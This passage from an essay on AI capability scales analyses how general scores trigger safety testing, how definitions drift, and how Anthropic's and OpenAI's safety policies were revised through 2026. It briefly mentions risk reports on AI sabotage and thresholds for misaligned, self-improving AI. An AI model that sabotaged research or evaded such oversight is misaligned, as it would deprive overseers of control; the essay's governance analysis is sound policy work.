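The design also keeps much of the appeal of a single scale. A company can publish both results together, for example "Competent in 8 of 10 domains; hacking safeguards required", so readers get a simple description and can immediately see whether the developer has had to act. A large rise in the general score can also prompt experts to look for dangers that are not on the list, which is better than guessing which safeguards an unknown danger requires.

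### How this design can fail

Version D, which its developer had trained on laboratory protocols, shows the most serious failure. The one-day checks are meant to catch such cases. If the general score prompts full tests for 80% of the versions that cross a dangerous threshold, and the one-day checks catch 70% of the rest, the share missed falls from 20% to 6%. It would fall less if a poor choice of tools made both the general score and the one-day checks understate the same model's ability.

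A developer should therefore also run full tests at fixed intervals and after any major training in a dangerous subject, whatever the general score.

Developers must never use the general score as a reason to skip a safety test that other evidence supports. The IAEA advises countries not to use INES ratings to choose which events to review, because an event rated at Level 0 can still offer important lessons. Likewise, a model with a low general score can still have one dangerous ability. Developers may be tempted to rely on the low score when a full assessment would delay a release.

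The rule can also stop working, without anyone changing it, when scores approach the maximum. Once a model scores 97 out of 100, as leading models have on ARC-AGI-3, no later model can score 5 points higher, so the score will never trigger another full test. A developer that relied on such a benchmark would need to replace it before scores got that high, and fully test the first model measured on the replacement.

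A developer will still have some reason to keep the general score low, because a high one leads to weeks of extra testing. It could choose a test on which its new model improves very little. But the testing costs much less than withdrawing a product or losing a share of revenue, so the temptation is smaller than it would be if the general level triggered safeguards directly. The developer could reduce the temptation further by publishing the choice of test and the required rise before training the model.

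## Revising a scale without moving the goalposts

Even a developer that publishes its definitions before training a model will sometimes find that the wording is ambiguous or that a test is much easier than it looked. Such flaws are worth fixing, but revising a definition can cause *definition drift*, in which the meaning of a level changes while its name stays the same.

### Correcting, raising and releasing

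A correction brings the wording of a definition closer to what its writers originally meant. Raising a standard means requiring more than they meant. A third kind of revision releases a developer from a commitment, so the developer has fewer duties when a model reaches the same capability.

Raising the threshold for a level on an AGI progress scale makes the level harder to claim, which guards against hype. But if a threshold triggers safeguards, raising it makes them start later, so a company that announces a "more demanding" threshold may be loosening its policy.

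A reader can test a revision by applying the old and new wording to the same models, including a few hypothetical ones near the boundary. If the revision changes only classifications that the writers can show were mistaken, it is a correction. If some model would have needed safeguards under the old wording but not under the new, the developer has released itself from an obligation, whatever it calls the change, though it may still have been right to do so.

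Honest corrections to a scale or threshold tend to come when a model has just reached it or is about to, which is also when the temptation to cheat is greatest. People usually find out that a test of intelligence is too easy only when a machine passes it, and a company has little reason to study a threshold's wording closely until one of its models gets near it. The timing of a revision is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

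### What drift costs

A scale is useless for comparing systems over time if its required scores change without notice. Suppose a system needs 60% to be rated Competent in 2026, and the scale's maintainers quietly raise the required score to 70% in 2028. A 2026 model that scored 62% stays on record as Competent, while a 2028 model that scores 68% doesn't earn that rating. Anyone who reads only the labels will conclude that the newer model is weaker.

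Small increases to a safeguard threshold can add up and leave people unprotected. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a score of 100 because it believes danger begins there. Each time a model comes close, the developer finds a plausible reason to raise the threshold by 10%. After five revisions the threshold is about 161, and a model that scores 150 triggers no extra safeguards. None of the five changes looks large, so reviewers have to compare each new threshold with the original as well as with the previous one.

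### Solved tasks and the meaning of intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter observed that once someone programs a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of thinking. He credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a short version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that his original remark defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition, no machine can ever be intelligent, because anything a machine does stops counting as intelligence.

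Hofstadter also guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and imagined one that declined a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and it could do nothing but play chess. People had used chess as a stand-in for general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it was a poor one. Those who then stopped using it that way were not moving the goalposts.

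The Turing test is a harder case. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. That is well above the 30% minimum implied by Turing's prediction, yet few people called GPT-4.5 AGI.

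Skeptics can fairly reply that a five-minute chat rewards charm more than ability. This reply is more convincing from people who made it before a model did well in such chats than from people who noticed the weakness only afterward. The rules of Metaculus's 2020 forecasting question about AGI, for instance, already required a much longer and stricter test.

A skeptic who rejects an old test should also be able to name an ability that the system lacks even though the test was supposed to indicate it. If the replacement is supposed to represent ordinary human intelligence, ordinary people should be able to pass it. They couldn't write the Oscar-caliber screenplay in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Testers who want a harder test can give it a new name, as ARC Prize does by numbering its tests, so readers can tell that scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 aren't comparable.

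### OpenAI's public definitions of AGI

Companies that hope to build AGI can shift the standard too, usually in the other direction. OpenAI and its leaders have described AGI in several ways:

| Year | Where | Description of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| 2023 | OpenAI's post *Planning for AGI and beyond* | AI systems that are generally smarter than humans |
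| 2025 | Sam Altman's post *Three Observations* | A system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields |
| 2026 | Greg Brockman at the launch of Astra | A "mission concept or spiritual concept" |

Between the charter and Altman's post, "outperform" became "human level", "most" became "many", and the requirement of high autonomy disappeared. Each change makes the standard easier to meet. Astra's results on the Remote Labor Index count against it under the charter's standard, but someone could reasonably say that it works at human level in many fields.

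In Altman's defense, he was writing a blog post, not a charter. He called AGI a weakly defined term and said in a footnote that the post was not meant to alter the definition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Still, OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by giving the looser idea a different name.

The charter's definition can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. People tend to pay less for work once machines do it cheaply. If AI took over more than half of today's paid work and the price of that work collapsed, the remaining work would make up most of what was still economically valuable, and the same AI might no longer qualify as AGI. A designer can prevent this by tying the definition to a date, such as "most work that people were paid for in 2018".

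### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Changes to safeguard triggers are easier to trace, at least at Anthropic, which keeps a changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions issued between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The company does not appear to have published a later one by early December. The last column gives the effect on Anthropic's obligations.

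| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication no longer triggers ASL-3; new threshold for AI research | Loosened one trigger, added another |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two | Mostly tightened |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
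| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; regular risk reports required | Fewer firm commitments, more disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Automated-research threshold reworded | Mixed |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The independent trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of weapons reworded | Mixed |
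| 3.4, July 2026 | Automated-research threshold reworded again; every redaction must be disclosed; fewer staff see complete risk reports | Mixed |

Revising a single sentence can make a threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Before May 2026, a model reached the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" a team, such as a moderately resourced one with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model has to be able to substitute for scarce specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19. A model that made specialists much faster without replacing them might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that could replace the specialists needed for a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. Readers therefore have to judge each change separately, because an overall verdict on a version can hide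 changes that work in opposite directions.

### The trigger that became a checkpoint

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its autonomous-replication threshold into a checkpoint. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, required ASL-3.

This was a release, because the same model would have required ASL-3 before the change but not after it. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change, since the original level was a placeholder and the same update added the company's first threshold for AI research. But the changelog states only Anthropic's new belief, not the evidence that led to it, so outsiders cannot check it.

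Anthropic also admitted to some lapses that month. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first amending the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one domain had not been built around the sixfold buffer. The new policy extended the deadline to six months, stopped naming specific tests and dropped the buffer.

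A critic could say that Anthropic rewrote the rules it had broken. Anthropic answered that the lapses posed minimal risk and showed that the rules were too rigid. For example, it said the late tests were delayed because teams had been improving their elicitation. That is believable, and readers can debate the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. Still, a developer in this position should comply with the old rule before proposing a new one, so that failing to meet a rule never becomes the reason to relax it. Anthropic now takes a similar position on its published safety goals, saying it will strive not to make them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

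### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic described the May 2025 version of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this language and separated company plans from industry recommendations.

Besides competitors who don't pause and the ambiguous evidence on biology, Anthropic gave the practical reason that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. It cited a report in which RAND called the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its future safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

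Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In a personal post, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, describe how Anthropic broadened that warning. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The warning was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise to pause was firm.

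Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, use the footnote and be tempted to argue that its models added little risk, or drop the promise openly and disclose more. They prefer the third, and note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without disclosing more in return, and that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work.

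Their most serious criticism is that the rewrite dropped the pause, which would have been a costly, credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was real. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release will not get the same reaction from the public or governments. The rewrite also changed where Anthropic starts. It used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

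Those conditions will be hard to satisfy. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is ahead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell. With OpenAI and Google releasing new models every few weeks in late 2026, such evidence seems unlikely. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

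Anthropic's argument about competitors is a good reason not to promise an unlimited pause, but it doesn't rule out promising a shorter one, such as a 60-day delay while outsiders examine the evidence. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before releasing a very capable model.

### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other:

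| Version | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, lower threshold | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher |
| 2.1, upper threshold | A model that can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, *or* progress at double the rate expected without AI's help |
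| 3.4 | The same replacement test, *or* progress at double both that rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds set in 2025. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks from misaligned AI.

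Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and its new policy requires regular reports on similar risks, so the public lost less than it might seem from the dates. But the new policy released Anthropic from a duty that was close to taking effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the two tests that remain today. Anthropic says that by compressing two years into one it had meant doubling the rate of AI progress, but readers had pointed out that this could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers. If, for example, progress grows with the square root of research work when computing power is fixed, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 41%, and they would have to become four times as productive to double it.

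This part of the April change looks like a genuine correction, since "two years of AI progress" refers more naturally to progress than to productivity. The replacement test tightened the policy by adding a second way for models to reach the threshold.

Anthropic's current wording requires overall progress in AI capabilities to reach double the fastest rate that AI sustained over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, rather than from more staff, computing power or general productivity. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues. The April wording required only that greater acceleration *could* follow.

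The same threshold determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. It also determines when Anthropic's promises can apply to delay because of a lead or competitors' protections. Rewording the threshold's definition can therefore postpone several duties at once.

### OpenAI's promised revision

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment and to suit more capable models, but it gave no deadline. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the rulebook was outdated and that OpenAI was rewriting all of it. OpenAI used milder wording, promising an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework.

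OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by early December, more than three months later. On September 28, it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases in training. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its safety posts, shows no revised framework between October 7 and November 9, and the overview of safeguards that OpenAI published on November 18 does not appear to be a revised framework either. The latest version is still OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025).

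OpenAI did handle one part of the transition well by keeping the old threshold in force while it worked on the new rules. On September 1, it used that threshold to designate Astra as Critical. If it had suspended the framework during the rewrite, no formal trigger would have applied to Astra. Because of the delay, however, the requirements for a Critical model are scattered across blog posts, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI is meeting them.

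*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the 2025 version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, but was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. A revision can easily be better written and less binding, so it seems worth checking what the next one commits OpenAI to as well as how clear it is.

Readers should also check whether a revision has dropped any dangers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion, arguing that a company needs to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. Some dangers move to another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a section on how OpenAI updates and approves it. A single public list of where each danger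 has moved would make these changes easier to follow.

### A procedure for changing a definition

The following steps would let a developer fix its mistakes while making it hard to loosen a policy unnoticed:

1. Give every definition a version number and a date, keep the old text online and mark every changed word.
2. State the reason for each change, and whether it corrects a definition, raises a standard or releases the developer from a commitment.
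3. Score the same models under the old and new wording, and publish both results.
4. Keep the old trigger in force until the new one is ready, with its tests and safeguards in place.
5. Have outsiders review loosened terms before they take effect.

Rescoring earlier systems matters most for a ladder. When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they calculate both the old and new versions for a while so that they can compare figures across the change. Suppose three systems score 40, 60 and 80 under version 1 of a ladder's test and 34, 51 and 68 under version 2. Scores under version 2 are 15% lower, so a later system that scores 60 under version 2 would probably have scored about 71 under version 1. Without scores for the same systems under both versions, the later system would seem no better than the one that scored 60 under version 1.

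For a trigger, the overlap prevents a gap in protection. If a company retires a threshold in March and its replacement is not ready until June, neither applies to a model released in April. While both thresholds are in force, the stricter one should apply.

Only changes that loosen a policy need to wait for outside review. A developer that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its policy the same day. Anthropic already has most of what such a review would require. Outside reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company, and the independent trust has to approve the reviewers. But changes to the policy itself need only the board's approval, in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic can publish them on the day they take effect.

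This procedure might lead developers to write vaguer definitions, which they could reinterpret without revising them. To discourage this, a developer should publish a few worked examples with each definition and treat a change in the verdict on any example as a revision.

### The July 2026 change as a test

Anthropic's latest rewording of the automated-research threshold does well on the first two steps. It has a version number and a date, and Anthropic gives an unusually specific reason for it. People had asked whether AI progress would cross the threshold if it were constant or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI's help. Anthropic said it would not, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may not accelerate.

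Anthropic's changelog does not score any model under both wordings. The next table applies both to three hypothetical situations, with progress in points per year on some general measure. In all three, the fastest past rate was also the rate of 2018–2024, models cannot yet replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and the other conditions hold.

| Situation | Expected rate without AI's help | Fastest past rate | Actual rate | February wording | April wording | July wording |
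|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady rate | 10 | 10 | 20 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 5 | 10 | 10 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| AI more than makes up for it | 5 | 10 | 15 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |

Compared with the April wording, the July wording is a release, because a model in either of the last two situations would no longer cross the threshold. Compared with the February wording, it looks more like a correction, because it leads to the same result in all three situations. This supports Anthropic's account of what it originally meant. The July wording is also an improvement in one respect, because the past rate of progress is at least on record, while nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help.

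However, the new wording goes further than the reason Anthropic gave. In the last situation, AI has tripled the rate of progress, which is now 50% faster than ever before rather than constant or slowing, yet the threshold is not crossed. The model would also be just as useful to a thief as if Anthropic's other sources of progress had not slowed.

The change also falls short on the last two steps. Anthropic replaced the April wording without a period in which both applied, and its policy did not require outsiders to review the change. Anthropic could fix much of this by keeping the April wording as a separate, earlier trigger for an outside review of its risk reports, while the July wording decides when the heavier measures apply. It has already suggested adding an earlier threshold like this. If the earlier trigger led to an unnecessary review, that would take about a month of the reviewers'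 time but would not stop anyone from using the model.
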